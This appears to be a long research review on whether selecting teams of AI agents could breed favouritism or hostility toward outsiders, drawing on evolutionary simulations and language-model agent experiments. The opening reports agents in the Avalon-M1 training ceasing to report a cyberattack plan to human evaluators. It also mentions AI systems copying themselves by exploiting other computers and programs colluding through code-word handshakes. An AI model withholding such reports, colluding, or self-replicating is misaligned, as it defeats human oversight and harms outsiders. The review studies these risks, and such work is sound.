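The Avalon-M1 tests offer a possible AI example. In one scenario, other agents pressed the model's agents to join a cyberattack. The model's agents refused throughout training, but the share of runs in which one of them reported the plan to the human evaluation team fell from 77% at step 50 to zero by the end. In another scenario, agents could report an unsafe product to a regulator, and the reporting rate fell from 68% to under 40% before mostly recovering. During the same training, the share of teams in which specialists planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

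Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, though they did not isolate the cause. The decline shows that a developer who checks only whether agents refuse to do harm could miss a large change in how the agents deal with anyone outside the team, even if failing to report is not hostility toward people.

Boudry doubts that selfishness comes with ability, because chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He adds that when a laboratory finds deceptive behaviour, it trains the next model to avoid it. This works for faults that the laboratory finds, but few ordinary tests of usefulness would reveal how a model behaves toward outsiders.

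Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without human control would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, but say that evolution did not cause this. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators should assess both what a model can do and whether the whole system around it can evolve.

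### Where the comparison with insects breaks down

The members of an AI team can be exact copies, whereas ants in most colonies are only relatives. If a developer builds rival teams from different agents and copies whole teams, selection can favour even more self-sacrifice than it does in ants. But if the teams are also copies of one another, with the same weights and instructions, there is no selection, because it makes no difference which team the developer copies.

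A developer can copy any member of a team of AI agents, including one that did well by cheating the others. Ant colonies largely avoid this problem because workers seldom breed. Avalon-M1 avoids it by training one set of weights on the team's total, so a specialist that the CEO dismisses leaves no fewer descendants than one that stays.

AI agents, unlike ants, can inherit what their predecessors learned, so a hostile habit could spread in a single round of copying. A correction could spread just as fast if the developer noticed the habit and trained it away. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems may also improve by design, without needing a useful random mutation.

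Inheritance follows family lines less closely in AI than in biology. Boudry and Friederich note that developers borrow from competitors and combine ideas from many earlier systems. An ant colony's genes stay largely separate from those of its neighbours, so harming the neighbours can help its own genes spread. If the next version of every AI team includes the losing team's best methods, the teams' lineages are less separate, so hostility can do less to benefit any one of them.

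Ants fight over the territory and food they need to survive, and nobody can make their colonies' reproduction depend on how well they treat their neighbours. A developer can select AI agents by how well they treat other teams, or give each team its own resources so that they have nothing to fight over. A developer can also create a rivalry by putting two teams in one environment and keeping only the winner.

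## Simulations in which artificial agents evolved group bias

The warring groups in Choi and Bowles's model could kill one another. In most other simulations of group bias, agents can only help or refuse to help, and many still evolve to refuse outsiders. These agents are much simpler than language models. Most consist of a few numbers or a short list of rules, so researchers can often work out exactly why a bias spread.

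### Helping only one's own tag

The political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published the best-known of these models in 2006. Its agents occupy a 50-by-50 grid, with opposite edges joined so that every cell has four neighbours. Each agent has one of four visible tags and two inherited rules, one for whether it helps neighbours with its own tag and one for whether it helps those with a different tag.

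The grid starts empty. In each cycle, an agent with random traits arrives in a random empty cell, and then every agent meets each of its neighbours. Each agent's chance of reproducing starts the cycle at 0.12. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 0.01 and raises the neighbour's by 0.03. An agent that reproduces puts a copy of itself in an empty cell next to its own, and each trait of the copy has a 0.5% chance of mutating. Finally, each agent has a 10% chance of dying. Hammond and Axelrod ran the model for 2,000 cycles and averaged the results from the last 100.

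| Strategy | Helps its own tag | Helps other tags | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No | 75% |
| Humanitarian | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Selfish | No | No | 8% |
| Traitorous | No | Yes | 2% |

Doubling or halving the size of the grid, the number of tags or the cost of helping changed these shares very little.

The ethnocentric agents exclude foreigners but do nothing worse to them. A foreign neighbour gets 0 from an ethnocentric agent, the same as from an empty cell, instead of 0.03. No agent can take anything from another or accept a loss to hurt it, so the model can't show whether exploitation or spite would have spread if they had been possible.

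### Why the excluders win

Hammond and Axelrod themselves attributed the success of ethnocentric agents to how they deal with free-riders. When a cluster of ethnocentric agents borders a cluster of selfish agents with a different tag, the ethnocentric agents help each other but not the selfish agents, so they reproduce faster and fill the free space between the clusters. Humanitarians would help the selfish agents too, and seem to have no defence against them.

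Later researchers tested this explanation by barring some strategies. The table shows how many agents used each strategy at the end, averaged over ten runs.

| Strategies allowed | Ethnocentric | Humanitarian | Selfish | Traitorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1,183 | 229 | 123 | 47 |
| Ethnocentric and selfish | 1,414 | – | 157 | – |
| Humanitarian and selfish | – | 1,517 | 143 | – |
| Ethnocentric and humanitarian | 1,369 | 257 | – | – |
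| Ethnocentric only | 1,615 | – | – | – |
| Humanitarian only | – | 1,707 | – | – |
| Selfish only | – | – | 659 | – |

Free-riders can't explain why ethnocentrism wins. Humanitarians do as well against selfish agents as ethnocentric agents do, and ethnocentric agents outnumber humanitarians by about five to one with or without free-riders. Selfish agents do badly against either strategy because their neighbours are mostly their own relatives, who are selfish too.

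Ethnocentric agents gain their advantage at the borders between clusters. Suppose an agent has two neighbours with its own tag, who help it and receive its help, and two with a different tag. If the agent is ethnocentric and the foreigners are humanitarian, its chance of reproducing is 0.12 + 2(0.02) + 2(0.03) = 0.22. If the agent is instead humanitarian and the foreigners are ethnocentric, its chance is 0.12 + 2(0.02) − 2(0.01) = 0.14. Ethnocentric agents are therefore more likely to fill any cell that becomes free along the border.

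Agents on the border between two ethnocentric clusters have a 0.16 chance of reproducing, compared with 0.20 if both clusters are humanitarian. Exclusion spreads even though everyone would be better off without it. A grid of only ethnocentric agents holds about 5% fewer agents than a grid of only humanitarians.

The timing also fits this explanation. Humanitarian and ethnocentric agents competed closely until about cycle 300, when the grid filled up and the clusters met. Humanitarians led early in 16 of the 50 runs, but ethnocentric agents eventually dominated in all of them.

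Each agent in this model reproduces according to its own payoffs, so exclusion can spread without selection of whole groups. But like the parochialists described earlier, ethnocentric agents depend on outsiders that keep helping them despite getting no help in return. In this model, humanitarians keep helping because agents have no memory of who refused them.

The result also depends on offspring staying close to their parents. A tag has no built-in link to a strategy, but on this grid a neighbour with the same tag is probably a close relative with the same rules. If offspring could land anywhere, a selfish mutant could receive help from everyone who shared its tag, and the tag would soon stop being a reliable sign of an agent's strategy. Arne Traulsen, Martin Nowak and others have modelled populations in which any two agents can meet. In those models, help restricted to one's own tag evolves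 only with many tags and under restrictive assumptions about mutation.

Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, varied the assumptions about location and found that Hammond and Axelrod's results were sensitive to them. More cooperation evolved when Bausch removed the groups. The table above is consistent with this. Without tags, an agent can only help everyone or nobody, and in the runs with just those two strategies, 91% of agents helped everyone. So agents on this grid don't need to exclude outsiders to cooperate.

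In most training runs, agents have no fixed neighbours. Sorting copies into teams at random breaks the link between a tag and a strategy, but building each team from clones makes that link even stronger than it is on the grid.

### Prejudice that spreads by copying

Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, modelled a process closer to copying agents by score. Their 100 agents belong to five sub-populations, each with a permanent trait. Agents meet in pairs, and one decides whether to help the other. An agent that helps loses 70% as much as the other gains, but its reputation rises, on a scale from −5 to 5.

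An agent decides whether to help another by comparing the other's reputation with its own. The strategy that comes to dominate is to help anyone whose reputation is at least as high. An agent with prejudice $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies an outsider's reputation by $1-\alpha$ before making the comparison.

For example, an agent with a reputation of 3 meets an outsider with a reputation of 4. If the agent is unprejudiced, it helps. If its prejudice is 0.5, it treats the outsider's reputation as 2 and refuses. Its general reputation falls, but its own group applies the same discount and considers the refusal justified, so its reputation there is unharmed. (The formula has an odd side effect: a prejudiced agent takes a disreputable outsider to be better than it is, since half of −4 is −2.)

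Agents with the same trait and the same level of prejudice form a group. After every 5,000 encounters, some agents copy another agent's strategy, and agents with higher scores are more likely to be copied. Each copied element has a 1% chance of mutating.

All the agents began without prejudice. When Whitaker and colleagues also let selection shape whom agents dealt with and whom they copied, high levels of prejudice emerged within 10,000 generations. Agents came to deal mostly with their own group and to copy mostly from it. Prejudiced agents benefited by not helping outsiders. As they multiplied, unprejudiced agents gave more and more help to groups that did not help them in return.

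The researchers then fixed the patterns of contact and copying to see what kept prejudice down:

- **Contact.** Prejudice stayed low when more than 80% of encounters were with outsiders. Agents then depended on strangers for help, and refusing strangers damaged the reputation that strangers looked at.
- **Copying.** Average prejudice was lower when agents copied from the whole population and not just their own group. But the level also varied more, with occasional outbreaks of strong prejudice.
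- **Number of sub-populations.** In a population that began fully prejudiced, having more sub-populations reduced prejudice, but only when about 90% of encounters were with outsiders.
- **Size.** When one sub-population had 90 agents and the other 10, prejudice took hold in the small one and then spread to the large one. This did not happen when they were equal in size.
- **Cost.** Cheaper helping produced less prejudice, since refusing saved less.

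The overall rate of helping is a poor guide to how prejudiced a population is. A rate of about 70% occurred both in populations with average prejudice below 0.1 and in populations with average prejudice between 0.6 and 0.7. In the prejudiced populations, 80% to 90% of encounters were within the group, so refusals to help outsiders hardly affected the overall rate.

The assumption that a group excuses its members' refusals probably matters a great deal. Nakamura and Masuda (2012) write in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* that favouritism toward insiders doesn't easily persist under selection. Earlier models produced it by giving agents a double standard, such as counting help as good only when it goes to an insider. In their own model, sharing reputations within each group encourages favouritism. Whitaker and colleagues built a double standard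 into their model, so selection determined how prejudiced the agents were but not whether their groups approved.

Group bias can also arise without selection, as it did in two models where biased agents left no more copies than others. In the model from *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019), all agents learn and decide in the same way, and their groups are random. The agents tend to see outsiders as alike, so a bad experience with one outsider lowers their opinion of its whole group. This is enough to make them favour insiders. Agents in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) have a built-in need for affiliation and can fight. When two hostile groups meet, members turn their aggression on the other group because they lose less affiliation that way. Most of the time, however, the two groups coexisted peacefully.

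### The secret handshake

Agents without tags can recognise each other by their behaviour. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson worked out the consequences using what he called the "secret handshake".

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose everyone in a large population defects, and a mutant appears that sends a signal before playing, which doesn't affect its score. It cooperates with anyone that sends the signal back and defects against everyone else. It gets 1 point against a defector, the same as defectors get against each other, and 3 when it meets one of its own kind.

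The handshake fails when another mutant sends the signal and then defects. If 20% of the population uses the handshake honestly and everyone else defects, the average scores are

| Player | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defector | 1 | 1.0 |
| Honest user of the handshake | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 | 1.4 |
| Rare imitator | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 | 1.8 |

As imitators spread, the signal stops predicting cooperation, and the population goes back to defecting. Robson concluded that the handshake can produce only temporary cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

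Imitators are less of a problem in other games. If two players do best by choosing the same action, an agent that gives the signal and then acts differently hurts itself. If the same pair plays the prisoner's dilemma many times, a cheated player can stop cooperating, and Robson argued that cooperation then becomes inevitable in the end. *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 2001) studies repeated play with a signal that lowers the sender's payoff. As mutations become extremely rare, the populations in its model cooperate some of the time, but not necessarily always.

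### The Southampton team

In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton used a handshake between its programs to win a recreation of Axelrod's iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, in which every program plays a long series of rounds against every other. The organisers added noise, which sometimes changed a program's move, and let researchers enter more than one program. Nick Jennings, a member of the team, said they had devised "a way for computer agents to recognise and collude with one another" (University of Southampton, 2004).

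*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the four teams of 28 programs that the Southampton researchers entered. Each team had one leader, and the rest were ordinary members. Every program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a code word, and compared its opponent's opening moves with the code words it knew.

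| An ordinary member meets | It then | Its points per round | The other's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary member | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Its leader, who defects | Cooperates | 0 | 5 |
| A stranger who cooperates | Defects | 5 | 0 |
| A stranger who defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

These are the scores after the opening moves, ignoring noise. Ordinary members sacrificed their own scores to raise the leader's and kept strangers' scores as low as they could. The leader was less hostile and played tit-for-tat with strangers, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. It won with 13% more points than the next competitor.

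The Southampton researchers designed the code words, the self-sacrifice and the defection against strangers, so the contest isn't evidence that any of them would evolve.

Rogers and colleagues later tested a team of one leader and four ordinary members against 18 standard programs, with one move in ten going wrong. The leader averaged 2.57 points per round, the members 2.29 and the best outsider 2.22. Without the team, the best standard program averaged 2.41, and all 18 scored lower when the team was present.

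The researchers also guarded against imitators. Each member kept checking that a supposed team-mate was cooperating, and began to defect if it stopped. Members let a program exploit them only if it used the leader's code word, which a rival had almost no chance of learning because each pair of programs met only once.

Noise was the greater difficulty. For a 2005 contest, the researchers used a code word of 15 moves. If one move in ten goes wrong, only 21% of such sequences arrive intact, but their error-correcting code could repair up to three mistakes, which made 94% recognisable. Their leader won the noisy contest again, this time by 5%.

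Rogers and colleagues then found that selection can preserve a team like this, with a handshake, once it exists. They repeatedly drew pairs of programs at random and copied the one with the higher score into the next generation. A team program won 94% of the time when the team had a leader and four members, and 61% of the time when it had a leader and one member. In a contest without noise, members that sacrifice themselves score badly, and selection tends to remove them. With noise, cooperation among other programs tends to break down, and the members gain more from cooperating with each other than they lose to their leader.

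### Handshakes that nobody designed

Selection can also produce a handshake from scratch. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), Knight, Harper and colleagues evolved small programs to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each candidate started as half of a population of 8 to 12, and a rival strategy made up the other half. At each step, a player was copied, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaced a random player. This continued until only one strategy remained. The researchers selected candidates by how often they took over.

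They describe three programs that evolved in this way, two of which had handshakes. One opens by cooperating twice and then defecting, and goes on to cooperate with opponents that open the same way. The other opens by cooperating once and then defecting twice. It cooperates with copies of itself and two similar strategies, and defects against all the other players in the study apart from a few unusual cases.

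A program can defect early to identify its copies. Opening with only cooperation wouldn't distinguish them, because many other programs also open by cooperating. But an early defection risks provoking strangers that would otherwise have cooperated.

Programs evolved instead to earn the highest average score against many opponents apparently had no handshakes, and they typically didn't defect until their opponent had. Knight and colleagues conclude that the difference came from how the programs were selected. This is good evidence that relative scoring matters, because the game was the same and only the test of success had changed. It isn't conclusive, because only three programs were evolved under relative scoring, especially since one of them evolved no handshake and will cooperate with any strategy. That program was smaller and had evolved with 1% noise, either of which might have made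 a handshake harder to evolve or less reliable.

Handshakes help a program keep a population more than they help it take one over. When 13 copies of either handshake program faced a single newcomer, they survived more than 99% of the time on average. As single newcomers in a population of 14, the two programs ranked only 30th and 46th out of 164. A lone handshake program has no copies to cooperate with, and its early defection still lowers its score. The best invader, a program selected for its average score, took over 21% of the time, compared with 7% for a strategy with no advantage.

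These handshakes are also relevant to premise 5, that hostility persists toward outsiders met after training. The more hostile program rejects any opponent that doesn't give the right opening, so it would treat most newcomers as outsiders without having learned anything about them. A program that had learned to recognise and refuse one particular rival might leave newcomers alone.

### Learning agents selected by group

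All the agents described so far follow fixed rules during their lives. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used neural networks that learn, and selected part of each agent based on how well its group did.

Five agents at a time play one of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river, and cleaning earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so picking too many ruins the orchard for everyone. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

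Each agent has two networks. The policy network chooses actions and learns quickly from reward, both within and across games. The reward network gives the agent extra reward based on the recent earnings of all five players. Older earnings count for less, with an apple counting about half as much after 27 steps. The reward network changes more slowly, and only through selection.

In the most successful general method, all five players in a game share one reward network. Wang and colleagues copied policy networks according to each player's own score, but copied reward networks according to the group's total score. Groups without reward networks ended up with about 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Giving each agent its own reward network, selected by its own score, did not help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. Agents that shared a network selected by group score did as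 well as agents with a hand-designed dislike of inequality.

The evolved motives differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents apparently only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, they seemed to need more complicated motives, perhaps to discourage overpicking.

Agents in Harvest also fined each other less with the best version of the shared network than with individual reward networks. Each fine lowers the group's total by 51 points, so selection on that total discourages fining unless it prevents a greater loss. This resembles the decline in pecking among Muir's hens. Each group played in its own copy of the game, so the agents, like the caged hens, could not reach rival groups.

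The experiment didn't test how agents treat outsiders, and it could hardly have bred hostility toward them. Wang and colleagues drew new players at random for every game, so there were no lasting groups. All the players in a game had the same reward network, so no agent met another with different motives. Wang and colleagues note that random mixing also put little pressure on the reward network to treat particular players differently. The motive that evolved in Cleanup might well extend to an outsider, since it seems to have responded to whoever was playing, but no game included one.

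Related experiments have mostly studied how agents treat their kin. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), simulated parents evolved to feed their infants where infants had trouble surviving alone. The feeding depended on recognising kin and on relatives staying close together, much as ethnocentrism does on Hammond and Axelrod's grid. The digital cells in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System* (2021) evolved to share resources within kin groups even when group membership did not affect how they received resources. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) builds concern for relatives directly into the reward of learning agents, so any resulting favouritism is partly a product of the design.

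No published experiment appears to have selected learning agents by group and then tested them on strangers. Wang and colleagues' games have many of the necessary parts, including a way to harm another player at a small loss to oneself. A researcher would need to keep groups together for many rounds, mark their members, let rival groups into the same orchard and copy the groups that did best. The researcher could then replace one member with an equally capable stranger and see whether the others fined the stranger more.

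## How language-model agents treat outsiders

Several researchers have sorted language-model agents into groups, and many of the agents favoured members of their own group. This is weak evidence about selection, because a language model can acquire this bias in other ways. It learns from human writing, much of which is partisan. It also responds to its context, which is the text it is given when it acts, including its instructions and any record of earlier events.

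Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. A bias learned from human text should appear in an agent's first decision, before it has any history. A bias that comes from context should change when researchers rewrite the context but keep the same model. To show that selection produced a bias, they would have to give the same context to agents from before and after selection and find more bias in the later agents.

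### The minimal-group experiment

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues tested how little it takes for people to discriminate. They split participants into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred, and asked each person to divide money or points between two others. Participants knew only the recipients' code numbers and groups, and gained nothing from the division, so neither friendship nor self-interest could explain their choices. They were fairly even-handed but tended to give more to their own group. Some accepted less for their own group if that put it further ahead of the other.

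Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran a version of this experiment with 64 agents built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents played pupils at the same school, and the researchers split them at random into two equal groups. Each agent then divided points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff table. Column 7 treats both pupils equally, and lower columns favour the first pupil at the second one's expense. The choice did not affect the agent's own points.

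The three payoff tables differed in how much the second pupil lost when the first one gained. If one pupil was an insider and the other an outsider, the insider was always the first pupil. The last three columns of the table below give the average payoff-table column that agents chose for each pair of pupils.

| Outsider's loss from favouritism | Payoffs in column 7 | Payoffs in column 4 | Insider and outsider | Two insiders | Insider and human outsider |
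|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than the insider gains | 0 and 0 | 6 and −9 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| As much as the insider gains | 12 and 12 | 15 and 9 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Less than the insider gains | −2 and −2 | 7 and −8 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

Agents treated two insiders almost equally, and likewise two outsiders, but clearly favoured an insider over an outsider, even when the outsider lost more than the insider gained. The bias remained when the researchers swapped the rows of one payoff table, so a preference for low column numbers can't explain it.

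This is a membership swap, since the agent's own payoff is fixed and only a recipient's group changes. But every gain for the insider is a loss for the outsider, so the choices can't show whether agents were rewarding the insider or punishing the outsider. Including a neutral recipient, like the students in Bangkok who supported neither political camp, would have made it possible to tell which they were doing.

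The bias grew over repeated trials, perhaps because agents saved reflections on their choices to memory and later reread them. Nobody copied or discarded agents during the experiment, so selection can't have caused the growth.

In another version, the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, and the bias disappeared with all three payoff tables. It could return when agents came to doubt that the others were human. Wang and colleagues think the model learned from human writing to favour insiders, and separately learned a norm of fairness toward people that applies only when it believes people are present. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. No people took part, and the agents all ran on one small model and played schoolchildren.

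### When giving has a cost

These agents could favour insiders without giving anything up. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens when agents must give something up to be generous, using fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models in about 4,400 small societies.

A typical society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between an insider and an outsider, and its log records what it gave, what it received and who belonged to which group. Each agent then makes a series of one-off decisions. Favouritism is the insider's points minus the outsider's. The agent must give away all ten points in one version of the task and can keep some in the other.

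Without any history, twelve of the OpenAI models favoured insiders by more than 3 points in the free version, with a median of about 6. The median fell to about 2 in the costly version, partly because an agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide. When Chen deleted only the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter.

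When giving left an agent with less for itself, the history of play affected favouritism much more than the label did. Ten rounds of play increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, but rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect in some of the smaller models.

To find out what the agents were responding to, Chen gave them invented histories. In one, both groups favoured their own members, in another, everyone shared evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The table shows favouritism in points, with negative numbers where agents favoured outsiders.

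| Model | Label only, free | Label only, costly | Added by real history, costly | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone shared evenly | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
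| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

All eighteen models favoured outsiders after seeing their own group do so. Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed and have no fixed attachment to their group. An agent that only repeated what it had read about minimal-group experiments would have no reason to reverse its bias. But the tendency to conform may itself come from human writing.

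An individual's past behaviour could also matter more than the group's. In another invented history, groups favoured their own members, but one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the stingy insider.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism in ordinary play. Astra shared evenly in 590 of 592 decisions. But Astra and Sonnet favoured insiders by more than 5 points when given an invented history of groups favouring themselves. Astra had seemed impartial because its agents shared evenly from the start, so they saw almost nothing else. Opus copied its group's generosity to outsiders but mostly did not copy favouritism toward insiders.

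Agents in these societies could withhold points from outsiders but could not take points from them, so the results can't establish exploitation or spite. One result is close to exclusion. When GPT-5.6 Terra had a real history behind it, it gave nearly all its points to the insider and almost none to the outsider, even though it could have kept the points for itself.

### Whether the bias reaches new outsiders

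Premise 5 requires hostility to persist toward outsiders whom agents meet after training. The favouritism in Chen's societies extended to strangers who had a group label but had never played, and measured 3.5 points on GPT-4.1 mini. But it depended on the label, and fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models when Chen hid the labels and gave familiar agents new names. When agents changed groups, 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one.

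Most of this bias was in the agent's log, not its weights. An agent restarted with an empty log keeps only the smaller effect of the label alone. A developer who copies a biased agent's weights but not its log therefore leaves most of the bias behind.

In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where language-model agents gather food, reproduce and die, agents leave written artifacts that outlast them and influence later agents. Cooperative norms and attempts at government emerged. A norm of shutting out strangers could presumably persist through such artifacts, without any change to the model.

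Agents that treat other agents as outsiders may or may not treat people the same way. The agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment were fair to recipients they took to be human, and Chen's agents never dealt with people. A researcher could test this by giving agents a history in which other agents favour their own kind over people, then seeing how they treat a person they haven't met.

For now, the evidence supports a weaker version of premise 5, in which an agent's bias extends to new outsiders as long as the agent can see a label and a record of its group favouring itself. Such a bias is easier to change than one fixed in the weights. It is also easy to miss, since testing Astra only in ordinary play would have shown no bias.

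### Labels that divide a team

A label can have large effects when an agent loses nothing by favouring insiders. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of openly available models into two games. In one they had to agree on a leader, and in the other they repeatedly voted out a member until only a few remained. The group succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained by leading or by surviving the votes.

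Patterns of agreement among agents matched their model families more closely when accurate labels showed which family each agent belonged to. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, groups with accurate labels scored between 0.24 and 0.76, compared with 0.02 to 0.08 for groups without labels.

Agents also formed factions around false labels. When the researchers shuffled the family names or replaced them with colours, agents sided with those who shared their visible label. Similarly, when Brandt and colleagues altered an Argentine ant worker's scent, her nestmates attacked her.

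The factions made the groups worse at their task. In strictly cooperative tasks, the success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and groups took 30% more rounds on average. A developer who copied mixed teams according to their success would therefore tend to select against forming factions, provided that agents differed in this tendency and passed it on. The study measured agreement, so it doesn't establish that factions tried to vote outsiders out; their members may just have listened more to each other.

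*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) modelled 100 agents that formed opinions and learned whom to trust. Agents trusted others more when they agreed with them. In the simplest case, a biased agent overestimated its agreement with insiders and underestimated its agreement with outsiders. When the bias was weak or rare, the population split into two camps unrelated to the insider and outsider labels. When it was strong and common enough, agents trusted insiders and distrusted outsiders, sometimes regardless of their opinions. The researchers built the bias into the agents, so the results don't show where it would come from.

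### Threats from the other group

Context can also produce open hostility. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, divided 25 agents in a virtual town into two arbitrary groups and ran the town for three simulated days. They repeatedly inserted statements into each agent's perceptions and memory. Some agents read that they felt the other group threatened their safety and resources, some that it threatened their values and traditions, some both and some neither.

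Material threats led to more hostile acts, such as interrupting a discussion to denounce the other group. Threats to values had about half the effect (0.16 versus 0.33 on the statistical model's scale) and added almost nothing when a material threat was already present. Hostility declined over time even though the inserted statements continued.

Agents were also less hostile in the hour after peaceful contact with the other group. The researchers didn't assign this contact at random, so some of the difference may be because calmer agents had more peaceful contact.

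The model already had the capacity for hostility. Abdurahman and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with hostile responses, and when they artificially strengthened it, the average hostility of the model's responses rose from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. They chose Mistral models because they thought ChatGPT and Claude would suppress hostility, so other models might behave much more peacefully in the same town.

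Telling an agent that it strongly feels threatened also comes close to telling it how to behave. Because the threat always came from the other group, the experiment doesn't separate hostility toward outsiders from self-defence. The researchers could have separated them by telling some agents that the threat came from their own group.

Chen ran a similar comparison with invented events. When two insiders mistreated an agent for five rounds, it later gave them almost nothing. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, it also gave much less to insiders who had taken no part, and it mostly kept the points instead of giving them to outsiders. When the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent, its favouritism toward insiders rose on some models and fell on others, with no general trend.

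Poverty had a clearer effect. In societies with three groups of unequal wealth, GPT-4.1 agents in the poorest group favoured insiders by 5.5 points, compared with 1.2 in the richest. Across the OpenAI models as a whole, agents in the poorest group also favoured insiders more than those in the richest.

### Selection with the Moran process

None of the experiments on labels or threats copied agents according to how well they did. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) did this with strategies written by language models. The study used the Moran process, a simple model of selection in which copies, mostly of high scorers, replace random individuals in a population of fixed size until only one type remains. Knight and colleagues tested their handshake programs the same way.

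If a type starts with $i$ of the $N$ individuals and always scores $r$ times as much as the others, its chance of taking over is

$$\rho = \frac{1-r^{-i}}{1-r^{-N}}$$

If a type held by $i$ of $N$ individuals has no advantage, its chance of taking over is $i/N$. Four individuals out of twelve will therefore take over by luck alone one time in three. If they score 10% more than the others, their chance rises to 47%.

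Zúñiga Bolívar asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using three styles of prompt for each model, for 12 combinations of model and prompt. Each population began with four agents of each attitude. For every match, an agent drew at random one of the 25 strategies for its attitude.

Cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations, across 500 runs of each. The neutral attitude was most common in the other two, in one of them by only 4 runs. Aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, always less than the 33% expected by chance.

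The scores from GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies show why, at least with the most direct style of prompt. Two cooperators each earned 3 points per round. When a cooperator met an aggressive agent, it retaliated, and both then earned only about 1.1. In the starting population, cooperators therefore averaged about 2.3 points and aggressive agents about 1.1.

Cooperation was less secure when eight of the twelve agents began as aggressive and one move in ten went wrong. Between 52% and 77% of runs then ended with everyone aggressive. Chance alone would produce 67%, and only three of the twelve combinations exceeded that, so these conditions mostly removed the cooperators' advantage and gave aggressive agents little advantage of their own. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a study by Willis and colleagues in which newer models led to worse social outcomes in populations of hundreds of agents.

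The populations contained no groups or strangers, and agents had no labels or relatives to favour. Aggressive agents could defect against each other as readily as against anyone else. The result is evidence against the idea that selection always favours aggression, but it doesn't test hostility toward outsiders. Selection acted on only three existing attitudes, and without mutation, a strategy that cooperates only with its own copies could not arise.

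### Families in a simulated wilderness

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, came closer to testing how agents treat insiders and outsiders. Their language-model agents live as prehistoric hunter-gatherers who can collect plants, hunt together, share food, rob, fight and have children. There are four types of agent, and each run begins with two of each. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who show similar concern for others, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents only about themselves. Children inherit their parents' type without mutation.

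The researchers changed the conditions and counted the runs in which each type still had members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive in the same run.

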